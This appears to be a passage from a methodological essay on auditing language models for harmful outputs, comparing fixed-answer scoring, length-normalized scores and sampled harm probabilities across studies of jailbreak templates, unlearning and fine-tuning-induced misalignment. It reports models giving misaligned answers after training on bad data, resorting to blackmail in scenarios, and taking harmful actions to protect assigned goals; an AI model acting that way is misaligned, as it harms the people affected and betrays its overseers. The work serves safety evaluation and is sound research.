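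If both answers have T tokens, T × S is the logarithm of the ratio between their sequence probabilities, so a positive S means that the model is more likely to write this particular harmful text than this particular harmless one. If the lengths differ, the sign of S can be misleading. For example, S is positive for a 100-token harmful answer with a score of 0.8 and a 20-token refusal with a score of 0.7, but the model is about four million times more likely to produce the refusal.

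A harmful answer can also remain negligibly rare after a large shift. For two 100-token answers, a ΔS of 0.45 multiplies the odds of the harmful answer relative to the harmless one by about 3 × 10¹⁹. If the harmful answer started at a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the harmless one's probability did not change, no user would ever see the harmful answer before or after training. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", and they estimated that separately by sampling answers.

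The difference can also rise because the harmless answer became less likely, so auditors should report the scores of both answers. Nadaf did this when comparing a model trained on bad data from four domains with a merger of four models, each trained on one of the domains. Joint training had a larger effect than merging on the misaligned answers alone, by 12.6 units of log-probability, but a smaller effect on the margin between misaligned and aligned answers, by 9.2 units, because the merged model had raised the aligned answers less.

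A control model trained on harmless data is just as important. In Nadaf's experiment, training on harmless data from four domains raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 units, compared with 128 for bad data, though the judge found far more misalignment in sampled answers from the model trained on bad data. Most of the rise therefore came from fine-tuning itself. Without the control, an auditor could have attributed all 128 units to the bad data.

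With these precautions, a rise in S is evidence that training has moved the model towards the harmful texts in the auditor's pairs. The choice of pairs still matters. Haseeb and Tahir took both answers in every pair from the model trained on medical advice, and they note that this may favour that model's style. A model trained on financial advice could start giving bad advice more often in its own words without any change in its S on those pairs.

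## The case for the total probability of a harmful meaning

Adding up the probabilities of many answers makes an audit's result depend much less on wording than scoring fixed texts does. The auditor has to decide which answers to include, and the set is different for the meaning probability and the harm probability.

Write r for the reference answer, C(r) for the set of all complete answers that say the same thing as r, and h(x, y) for the judge's label, which is 1 if answer y to query x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The meaning probability M and the harm probability H are

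M(r) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in C(r),

H = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y with h(x, y) = 1.

M measures how often the model gives a particular piece of advice. It suits an auditor worried about a specific secret, such as the missing step in a dangerous procedure. H measures how often the model gives any harmful answer, which is usually what a developer needs to know before a release.

The meaning probability (M) can fall while the harm probability (H) stays the same. In the toy model, M for "Use X" is 0.026 and H is 0.040. If further training makes the model recommend Y wherever it used to recommend X, M falls to zero, but H is still 0.040 because Y is harmful too.

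### Competition between wordings

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so each wording of an idea takes probability away from the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this distorts multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the tester replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" has the higher probability. In another example, the question is why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" has a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first is about 55 times as likely, although both answers are equally good.

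Holtzman and colleagues then reversed such questions, so that the model read each option first and scored the same fixed text after it. That text had a log-probability of about −12 after either time of night. But choosing by raw probability was more accurate on the reversed questions for only four of eight model sizes, less accurate for three and equally accurate for one. Competition can therefore make the probability of a single wording misleading without changing which option the model ranks highest.

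Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when it can change the winner. Let L be the list of options and G(ℓ) the set of all wordings of option ℓ, including ℓ itself. The probability lost to synonyms is

Σ [p(G(ℓ) | x) − p(ℓ | x)], summed over every ℓ in L.

Nobody can list every synonym, but the loss cannot be larger than the probability that falls outside the list. If A is the total probability of the listed options, the loss is at most 1 − A. Competition therefore cannot change the model's choice when

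1 − A < p(top option | x) − p(second option | x).

If the top option has probability 0.55 and the second has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would only reach 0.45. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition between synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the questions in each of three datasets when models trained to follow instructions saw the options and two worked examples in the prompt.

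This result is little help to an auditor. If "Use X" is the only listed answer in the toy model, 1 − A is 0.98, so the auditor learns only that the harm probability is between 0.02 and 1. On one set of exam questions, putting the options in the prompt raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average, while adding the question raised it by only about 3 percentage points. An auditor can't put the reference answer in the prompt, because the model would then be answering a different query. The condition also guarantees only the order of the options, but an auditor needs to know the size of the probability.

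### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) adds up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has probability 0.9, even though the probability is split almost evenly between two wordings. Kuhn and colleagues did this to measure a model's uncertainty about what to say separately from its uncertainty about how to phrase it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) later used the same idea to detect made-up answers.

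The method first samples several answers to a question. A smaller model, trained to detect when one statement follows from another, compares the answers in pairs, with the question included alongside each answer. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. The method then adds up the sequence probabilities within each group. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one question-answering benchmark and 95.5% on another.

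Those benchmarks mostly have short factual answers, and harmful advice is harder to group. "Use X, and open a window" implies "Use X", but the reverse isn't true, so the method would put them in different groups although both recommend X. An auditor estimating a meaning probability may do better to check only whether the sampled answer implies the reference answer. Long answers are also harder to compare. In some of its experiments, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) limits each pair of answers to 100 tokens before comparing them, which would cut off most of a detailed set of instructions.

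Without listing any wordings, an auditor can estimate the total probability of every way of stating a correct answer, though Kuhn and colleagues consider it intractable to find that total.

### Counting instead of adding

The harm probability is a sum over harmful answers. Multiplying each answer's probability by its label extends the sum to all answers without changing the total, because harmful answers have a label of 1 and the rest contribute zero:

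H = Σ p(y | x) × h(x, y), summed over every possible y.

A sum of values weighted by their probabilities is an expected value. If Y is an answer drawn at random from the model, then

H = E[h(x, Y)].

An auditor can therefore draw n independent answers, have the judge label them, and report the harmful share:

Ĥ = [h(x, y₁) + h(x, y₂) + … + h(x, y_n)] / n.

Each label has expected value H, so their average, Ĥ, is an unbiased estimate of H. Its standard error is √(H(1 − H)/n), which doesn't depend on the length of the answers or the number of harmful wordings. If each label instead records whether an answer gives the same advice as r, the average estimates the meaning probability.

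Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 answers, all different, and the judge labels 20 harmful. The estimate of H is 0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.012 to 0.031. If each harmful answer has 200 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.8, its sequence probability is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the 20 sum to less than 10⁻¹⁸. Both figures are right, because the auditor has seen only 20 of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ such answers it would take to make up a probability of 0.02. Each harmful answer in the sample adds 0.001 to the estimate, however unlikely its exact text was.

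Counting sampled answers doesn't require the model's token probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes this advantage for methods that weight groups by their share of the samples. An outsider can therefore audit a product by sending it queries. The answers will automatically reflect the product's system prompt and decoding settings, and the model's alternative tokenizations.

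Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, compared counting with scoring while working on a training method, for which they needed the probability P that a model answers correctly. One of their estimators picks an answer at random from a complete list of N correct wordings, computes its probability and multiplies by N. The other samples an answer from the model and checks whether it is correct. Both are right on average, but their worst-case variances for a single draw differ:

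- Scoring a listed wording: (N − 1) × P².
- Sampling and checking: P × (1 − P).

Scoring has no variance when there is only one correct wording, which is why it works well for passwords and memorized text. With 1,000 wordings and P = 0.02, scoring's worst-case variance is about 20 times that of sampling. Sampling has the lower worst-case variance whenever P is at least 1/N, where N is the number of wordings. Harmful advice usually has far more than 1,000 wordings, and no auditor has a complete list of them.

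### Three ways to get the sum wrong

Uncertainty researchers often combine sequence probabilities in ways that suit their purpose but would be mistakes in an audit. The 1,000 sampled answers show how large the errors can be. Suppose the 980 safe answers have 300 tokens each, again with a geometric mean probability of 0.8.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful share of the samples | 0.02 |
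| Sum of the 20 harmful sequence probabilities | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Sum of the 20 harmful length-normalized scores | 16 |
| Sum of the 20 harmful sequence probabilities, divided by the sum for all 1,000 answers | 0.99999999 |

Adding the probabilities of only the listed answers gives a lower bound, which an audit should not report as an estimate. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) used such sums correctly in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. They estimated the probability of each meaning mainly from counts, and ruled out any value below the total probability of the distinct answers already seen with that meaning. Their method needed only 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' to detect hallucinations equally well. An auditor must include a repeated text only once when adding probabilities, but count every repeat when calculating the share of sampled answers with a given meaning.

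Normalizing for length inside the sum gives 16 in the example, which is too large to be a probability. In the toy model, the normalized scores of the four harmful answers add up to 0.37, about nine times the true harm probability. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses this normalization to stop long answers from dominating a measure of how varied a model's answers are. Ciosek and colleagues call this normalization heuristic. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, normalizing made a large difference to uncertainty scores on one benchmark and none on the other.

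The last row of the table comes from rescaling the sampled answers' probabilities so that they sum to one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does this to get a probability distribution over groups of answers, from which it calculates an uncertainty score. Rescaling treats the sampled answers as if they were all the answers the model could give. Each harmful answer in the example is 100 tokens shorter than a safe one and therefore about five billion times as probable, so the rescaled harm probability is almost 100%. If the safe answers were the shorter ones, it would be almost zero.

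*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) discusses how to estimate a sample's missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be something new. The classical Good–Turing method estimates it as the share of draws that appeared exactly once. All 1,000 texts in the example appeared once, so nearly all of the model's probability is on texts the auditor has not seen.

An auditor who both normalizes and rescales would get 16/800, or 0.02, in this example, but only because every answer has the same score and appeared once. Suppose instead that 900 of the draws were one identical refusal, 80 were other safe answers and 20 were harmful, with all the scores still equal. If the calculation counts each distinct text once, the result is 20/101, or about 0.2, which is ten times too high.

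### Reasoning chains

For a model that writes a chain of reasoning, z, before its answer, the answer's probability is the sum over chains

P(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over every possible z.

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability the model gives the answer when it doesn't reason first. Scoring an answer after one reasoning chain z gives only p(y | x, z), the answer's probability conditional on that chain.

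The total probability of a harmful answer can differ greatly from its probability after a single chain. Suppose that 95% of a model's chains end with a decision to refuse, after which the probability of a harmful answer is 0.0001. The other 5% end with a decision to help, after which it is 0.6. The total probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.03. An auditor who fixes one chain will get 0.0001, far below the total, 95% of the time and 0.6 the rest of the time. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains that an answer can also be likely even when each chain leading to it is unlikely, because many chains lead to it.

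In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to understand a reasoning model. In one experiment, they had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts that they selected because the answers varied, the model said yes 46% of the time on average, a rate that could not be seen from a single chain ending in yes or no.

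Another of their experiments used multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They took a chain of thought that the model had written after seeing the hint, gave the model part of it without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they included more of the chain, and the rise was usually gradual. A conditional probability therefore depends on which chain is fixed and how much of it. As *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) sets out, when only part of a chain is fixed, the answer's probability is still a sum over all the ways the reasoning could continue.

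The auditor can estimate H by counting, without a new formula. Each time, the auditor draws a new chain and answer, and the judge labels the answer. The share labeled harmful estimates H over all chains. Drawing 100 answers after a single chain doesn't do this, because all 100 depend on that one chain. The auditor should also say what the judge reads. Angell and colleagues give a version of their estimator for reasoning models in which the judge sees only the final answer, and note that a judge could read the whole output instead. If the chain contains dangerous instructions but the answer is a refusal, the two choices give opposite labels.

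### Objections and first replies

Counting takes much more computation than scoring, which needs only a single run. To get a standard error of a tenth of H, an auditor needs about 100 × (1 − H)/H answers. That is 400 answers if H is 0.2, about 10,000 if it is 0.01, and about 100 million if it is one in a million. Special methods for rare events can reduce these numbers, but they aren't needed when harmful answers are common.

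The harm probability also depends on the judge. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities hold only for the judge models they used and could shift if the providers update those models. Judges also make errors, but the auditor can keep the sampled answers and have a second judge label them without running the audited model again.

A label of 1 or 0 doesn't distinguish a mildly harmful answer from a catastrophic one, so two models with the same H may pose very different risks. The counting method also works with finer labels. For example, Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and their judge sorted responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. The share of samples in each category is an unbiased estimate of that category's probability. If one piece of advice would be far worse than the rest, the auditor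 can report its meaning probability next to H.

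## How the choice changes an audit's conclusions

Suppose an auditor gives three models the same harmful request and wants to know which is the most dangerous. For models A and B, the auditor scores the same 10-token reference answer. Model C writes longer answers, so its reference answer gives the same advice in 40 tokens. For simplicity, assume the auditor also knows each model's harm probability exactly.

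| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the reference answer | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Sequence probability | 0.00098 | 0.00004 | 0.00013 |
| Length-normalized score | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Harm probability | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Harmful answers per million queries | 2,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Reference answer's share of the harm | 49% | 0.2% | 27% |

From most to least dangerous, the models rank A, C, B by sequence probability; C, A, B by length-normalized score; and B, A, C by harm probability. The last two rankings are exact opposites.

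Model B has the lowest sequence probability and the highest harm probability because it spreads its harm over many wordings. Write q for the sequence probability, H for the harm probability and f for the reference answer's share of the harm, so that H = q/f. Comparing B with A gives

H_B / H_A = (q_B / q_A) × (f_A / f_B) ≈ (1/24) × 244 ≈ 10.

Model A is 24 times as likely as model B to write the reference answer, but that answer's share of the total probability of harmful answers (f) is 244 times as large in A. B is therefore about ten times as likely as A to give a harmful answer. The ranking reverses in the same way between B and C. Sequence probability (q) ranks two models in the wrong order whenever the model with the lower q also has the lower f, and f differs by a larger factor than q. An auditor who scores only reference answers cannot find f.

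Model C has the highest normalized score because its tokens are the most predictable, with an average probability of 0.80. At that average, the model would write a 10-token answer 11% of the time, but it writes its actual 40-token answer only 0.013% of the time. The normalized score is 0.80 in both cases. Even with all its other harmful answers included, C does a quarter as much harm as A.

The choice of measure also determines which models pass. Suppose a developer will not release a model that answers this request harmfully more than once in 1,000 tries. All three models pass if the audit uses sequence probability, though A only just does, but A and B fail if it uses harm probability. Each model's sequence probability is a correct lower bound on its harm probability, but a lower bound below the limit doesn't show that the model meets the limit. The normalized score has no natural limit,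 and any cut-off strict enough to fail B would also fail A and C.

Sampling enough answers would rank the three models correctly. With 1,000 answers per model, the auditor can expect about 20 harmful ones from B, two from A and perhaps one from C, which is enough to show that B gives harmful answers most often but not to rank A and C. With 10,000, A should give about 20 and C about five. If all three models refuse under greedy decoding, an audit that takes one greedy answer from each would report zero for all of them.

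### One sentence against what the model writes

Real models can show discrepancies just as large. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs the same layers several times for each token. For each harmful prompt, they compared the probability of a sentence that starts to comply, such as "Sure, here is how to", with the probability of a fixed refusal sentence. At the model's normal setting, the complying sentence was more probable on 89.5% of the prompts. But when the model wrote its own answers, it refused 88.7% of the time and gave real help 7.9% of the time, leaving out garbled text.

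An auditor who took the more probable sentence as the model's likely behaviour would have been wrong about most of the prompts. The fixed refusal is only one of many ways a model can refuse. The complying sentence also repeats words from the request, which probably makes its tokens easy to predict. Azizi and colleagues used the comparison to track how one model changed between settings rather than to estimate a refusal rate.

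For copied text, the choice changes how many passages an audit counts as extractable. Cooper and colleagues called a passage extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. Of the Wikipedia passages they tested on the model OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% were extractable when only exact copies counted, and 2.57%, or 1.8 times as many, were extractable when near copies also counted. In some cases across their experiments, including near copies raised the probability from zero to more than 85%.

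### Greedy against sampled answers

A greedy answer can depend on a very small difference in probability. In Cooper and colleagues' *Great Gatsby* example, the greedy continuation is a near copy with a probability of 0.148, while the exact text has a probability of 0.143, so a greedy test for exact copying finds nothing.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, made an early case against relying on greedy answers. They drew 1,024 answers to a harmful query from each of three models and scored them for toxicity. Each model's average score was higher than its greedy answer's score. They also tested unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget particular material. Some pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores on a question but very different distributions of sampled scores. For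 two methods, though, the greedy score on the benchmark matched the average sampled score but did not show how much the answers varied.

The largest comparison on harmful requests is the one by Angell and colleagues, whose full results cover five models.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
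| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The sampled figures are 6 to 60 times the greedy ones, but the order of the models is the same in both columns, except that sampling breaks the tie between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agreement may be partly luck, because the greedy figures of 1.6%, 1.0% and 0.3% represent only five, three and one of the 313 queries.

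The tied pair is where Angell and colleagues found a change in ranking. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more. (The sentence reporting this prints the name as Llama-3.2-8B, which is not one of the five models.)

Two models can swap ranks like this when only the number of samples per query changes, because that number determines what the percentage measures. Suppose model D has a harm probability of 0.1 on 10 queries out of 100 and zero on the rest, while model E has a harm probability of 0.001 on 60 queries and zero on the rest. With one answer per query, D gives a harmful answer to about 1% of the queries and E to 0.06%. E overtakes D after about 180 samples per query, and after 10,000, E has given at least one harmful answer to 60% of the queries and D to 10%. Yet D's average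 harm probability is about 17 times E's. The percentage at 10,000 samples mostly measures how widely harm is spread over the queries, so the 74.0% and 63.9% don't show which model gives more harmful answers overall.

Unlearning research provides some evidence in favour of using greedy decoding to compare methods. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew many answers to each question from models that were supposed to have forgotten something, and measured the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. This score rose sharply with k for nearly every method. When asked for the number of a bus route, three unlearned models left it out of their greedy answers, but each gave the right number, 669, in the most revealing of 64 sampled answers. However, the ranking of the methods almost always stayed the same as the researchers changed k, the temperature and the truncation,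 and it matched the greedy ranking.

The bus example also has a weakness. The model labelled "Retrain", the usual name for one trained without the material in question, also gave 669 in its worst answer. The new route replaced route 666, so a model could guess 669 within 64 tries. Auditors need to compare a worst-of-64 score with the score of a model like "Retrain" to tell remembering from guessing.

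### Models that tie at zero

Greedy decoding can't rank models when all of them refuse. All four models in Kapoor and colleagues' tree search refused under greedy decoding. In the settings they report, the tree keeps at most two branches at each step and goes only eight tokens deep, so its harmful total is a bounded probability.

| Model | Harmful greedy answers | Bounded harmful probability, plain requests | Highest bounded probability over 18 jailbreaks | Rank correlation with sampled rates |
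|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.534 |

On plain requests, Mistral-7B's figure is about 50 times that of either Qwen model and about 100 times Llama's. When Kapoor and colleagues wrapped the requests in 18 standard jailbreak templates, Mistral's highest figure fell below those of the Qwen models, so the ranking depends on the queries as well as on the measure. Sampling could not rank Mistral and the two Qwen models on the wrapped requests, because at least one template drew a harmful answer to every behaviour from each of them, and all three scored 100%.

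The bounded probability can be higher or lower than the probability of a harmful answer. A judge that sees only the first eight tokens may count an answer as harmful even though the model would go on to refuse, which makes the figure too high. The figure can also be too low, because harm can begin after those tokens or on a branch that the tree leaves out.

To test whether the bounded probability predicts what the models write, Kapoor and colleagues put 30 behaviours into each of the 18 templates and drew 100 answers to each of the resulting 540 prompts. A different judge labelled these answers. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the bounded probability and the share of answers labelled harmful, which would be 1 if both put the prompts in the same order and about 0 if they were unrelated. The correlations range from 0.53 to 0.73. For normally distributed data,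 this would mean that ranking two random prompts by bounded probability gives the right order roughly 69% to 77% of the time. The link persisted after the researchers allowed for some behaviours and templates being riskier than others. Choosing the template with the highest bounded probability for each behaviour gave 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing at random.

These correlations are across prompts within one model. They support using the bounded probability to choose which prompts to sample from, but they don't show whether it ranks the four models correctly.

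Kapoor and colleagues' figures for plain requests are also slightly higher for Qwen2.5-7B (0.004) than for Llama-3.1-8B (0.002), whereas Angell and colleagues found that Llama gave harmful answers to more queries. Both results could be right if Qwen's harmful answers are concentrated in fewer queries, as with models D and E. But the two teams used different requests and judges, and the gap in Kapoor and colleagues' figures is small.

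### Fixed answers after fine-tuning

The studies of emergent misalignment compare fixed answers with sampled ones on the same models. Haseeb and Tahir tested their three fine-tuned models on nine prompts. They measured S, the per-token preference for the misaligned answer over the aligned one. They also sampled 16 answers to each prompt, or 144 per model, and had a judge label them. A separate test used 168 prompts with eight answers each.

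| Training data | S, nine prompts | Misaligned answers, nine prompts | Misaligned answers, 168 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −0.009 | 38.9% | 26.8% |
| Financial tips | 0.013 | 50.7% | 34.5% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 41.7% | 27.3% |

An S near zero means that the model assigns the two fixed texts about the same probability per token. An auditor who looked only for a clearly higher probability on the misaligned texts would not find one, even though these models gave misaligned answers around four times in ten. S also varies widely between prompts, which the averages hide. For the medical model, it ranges from −0.33 to 0.62. Each model has a positive S on only three or four of the nine prompts.

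A value of S near zero should not be read as "about half the time", even though that would roughly fit these rates. Haseeb and Tahir trained a control model on harmless medical advice, and its S averaged −0.151 on ten other prompts, also close to zero. In a pilot test with different questions, none of its 112 answers was misaligned. The prompts don't match, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a small difference in S can separate a model that never misbehaves from one that often does.

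The comparison with the original model did better. All three fine-tuned models had shifted towards the misaligned texts and gave many misaligned answers. The financial model had the largest average shift on the 50 main prompts and the highest sampled rate in both tests. The medical model had a higher S than the sports model but a lower sampled rate, though the sampled difference on the nine prompts was four answers out of 144. The fixed texts also came from the medical model, which may have raised its S.

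Nadaf found a sharper disagreement between scoring fixed answers and sampling new ones. Earlier work had shown that training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, while training on the same code presented as teaching material mostly doesn't. Nadaf's margin between fixed misaligned and aligned answers fits this pattern, because the first training step on insecure code moved it further than the first step on the teaching version. But when Nadaf sampled 400 answers from each trained model, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned for the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The sampled rates don't show the expected difference and, if anything, show the opposite.

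Nadaf preferred the margin because it can be differentiated, the judge's scoring is coarse, and the sampled rates did not distinguish the two kinds of training. The coarse scoring matters most near the cut-off. Answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned, and in one large set the judge gave more than four-fifths of the answers either 20 or 30. The failure to distinguish the two kinds of training is evidence against sampling only if the trained models behave differently, and a model of this size may not show the effect in its answers.

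The eight questions behind the sampled rates are a weak test, no matter how many answers are sampled. Three of the questions never produced a misaligned answer from any model, and the same question produced the most for every model.

The margin also provides only modest evidence for the expected order. The difference between the two kinds of training was consistent but small, about 7% of the effect they had in common. If someone drew one prompt's reading at random from each condition, the insecure-code reading would be higher only about 54% of the time. Training on the teaching version also raised the margin on average. The first-step calculation predicted how the margin would later change, which is different from predicting what the model would write.

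Length can still affect this margin. Nadaf matched the answers in each pair for length, but allowed a difference of up to 96 tokens because clearly misaligned answers tended to be long. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.1. If the misaligned answer is 96 tokens longer, the margin rises by 9.6, even though training did not specifically favor misalignment.

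Larger behavioural effects show up clearly in sampled answers. Nadaf's model trained on bad data from four domains gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the one trained on harmless data from four domains. These rates differed 27-fold, but the amount by which training had raised the log-probability of the fixed misaligned answers differed by only 11%, so the size of the rise is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves.

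### Choosing a label and taking an action

An auditor can avoid the wording problem by asking the model to choose between two labels, A for the harmful option and B for refusing, and reading the probability of each label. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether such a choice predicts what the model then does. They varied the goals and harms to create 252 conflicts in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful.

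In their most restricted test there was almost no gap. The model chose a label, or the researchers inserted one for it, and it then had to call one of two software tools, one for the harmful action and one for refusing. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful label and about 3% of the time after the refusal label. If w is the probability of the harmful label, then

probability of a harmful action ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × w.

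This works well when w is large. It is not very informative about rare harm, because even if w is one in a million, the model still takes the harmful action about 3% of the time, nearly always after choosing to refuse. The test also partly measures whether the model sticks to its earlier choice, since the label was in the text when the model acted.

The gap appeared when Jaipersaud and Creager changed the form of the task. They put 94 of the conflicts into fictional workplace stories and varied how they asked for the response. They then moved the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox, where the model worked as an agent over several steps.

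| Form of the task | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| Story, choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| Story, next action described in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Story, tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, messages open and harmful action named | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, messages open, action not named | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model must find the messages | 2.8% |

The label probability is about half the harmful share for tool calls in the same stories, and 13 times the 2.8% share in the hardest mailbox task. In 84% of those mailbox runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the 2.8% doesn't mean that it usually refused. It took the harmful action in about a sixth of the remaining runs. A more capable agent that found the messages more often might do more harm without being any more willing to do it.

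Each form of the task counts as a different query, so each has its own harm probability, and a label's probability under one form is not a lower bound for the probability under another. Adding the story divided the odds of the harmful label by roughly 1,900. It changed the order of the conflicts less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the conflicts with and without the story.

### What the cheaper measures can predict

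The best-supported use of a low-compute measure is sorting queries within one model. Kapoor and colleagues' correlations and the 0.69 for labels are high enough to help an auditor decide where to use a limited number of samples, but too low for reporting a rate. An auditor who relied on such a measure would also miss some dangerous queries that get low scores.

The evidence on comparing different models is much thinner. These harm experiments used only models with publicly available weights and at most 32 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues left out reasoning models and multi-turn conversations because of the computation required. Stronger safety training might concentrate a model's remaining harm in a few wordings, making reference answers more useful, or scatter it more widely, making them less useful. None of the experiments tests this on the largest current models.

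Sampling more answers can't make up for using too few prompts. If the harm probability varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over nine prompts has a standard error of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, however many answers the auditor draws for each. Using the same nine prompts for every model, as Haseeb and Tahir did, makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't show that the result would hold on other prompts.

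None of these studies computes the sequence probability, the normalized score and the harm probability for the same models and queries, so we don't yet know how often real models change rank as A, B and C do. Most of the computation needed to find out is in the sampling, and Angell and colleagues have already drawn about 15.7 million answers from their five models. Scoring one reference answer for each of the 313 queries with all five models would take 1,565 more runs.

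## Whether the total can be measured when harm is rare

Whether an auditor can measure the harm probability when harm is rare depends mainly on how rare it is and whether the auditor has the model's weights or only its text. A defender of fixed-answer scores can accept that the harm probability is the right quantity but object that it is impractical to measure for rare harms. Jones and colleagues scored fixed answers for roughly this reason. In audits where the objection holds, the auditor of a well-trained model has to choose between a precise figure for the wrong quantity and a useless estimate of the right one.

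### What plain sampling can do

An auditor who counts harmful answers in a plain sample needs about a million answers to estimate a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate that an event with a probability of one in a billion requires about 10¹¹ answers. A million answers for each of StrongREJECT's 313 queries would be 100 times as many as Angell and colleagues drew from each of their models.

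An auditor who only wants to show that harm is rarer than some limit needs far fewer answers. If the harm probability were 0.0003, the chance of getting 10,000 harmless answers in a row would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. Zero harmful answers in 10,000 therefore gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000. With n answers and no harm, the bound is about 3/n, so it takes 3,000 harmless answers to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3 million to rule out one in a million. A model just under the limit will usually give a few harmful answers in a sample of that size, and the auditor then has to draw a larger sample.

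When some sampled answers are harmful, the standard way to bound the harmful rate is the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934). Suppose k of n answers are harmful. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or more harmful answers would turn up 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. For 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. (A footnote by Angell and colleagues gives the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the lower end.) For one harmful answer in 10,000, it runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower.

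Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the interval's lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, and that the interval contains the true probability only with the chosen confidence. The interval also jumps whenever a harmful answer appears. An auditor should therefore fix the number of answers in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if the auditor stops when the interval looks convenient.

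### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Write p(y | x) for the audited model's probability of answer y and g(y | x) for the second model's. Multiplying and dividing each term of the harm probability by g gives

H = Σ p(y | x) × h(x, y) = Σ g(y | x) × w(y) × h(x, y), where w(y) = p(y | x) / g(y | x).

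The second sum is an average over answers from the second model, with each harmful answer counted at its weight, w. The auditor draws n answers from the second model, has the judge label them, and calculates

Ĥ = [w(y₁) × h(x, y₁) + … + w(y_n) × h(x, y_n)] / n.

Suppose half of the second model's answers are harmful and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002, meaning the second model is 5,000 times as likely as the audited one to write it. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.0002, or 0.0001. Each weight is a ratio of two sequence probabilities, so the calculation depends on them even though a sequence probability by itself indicates little about harm. The auditor has to compute p under the product's decoding settings, and an answer that those settings rule out gets a weight of zero.

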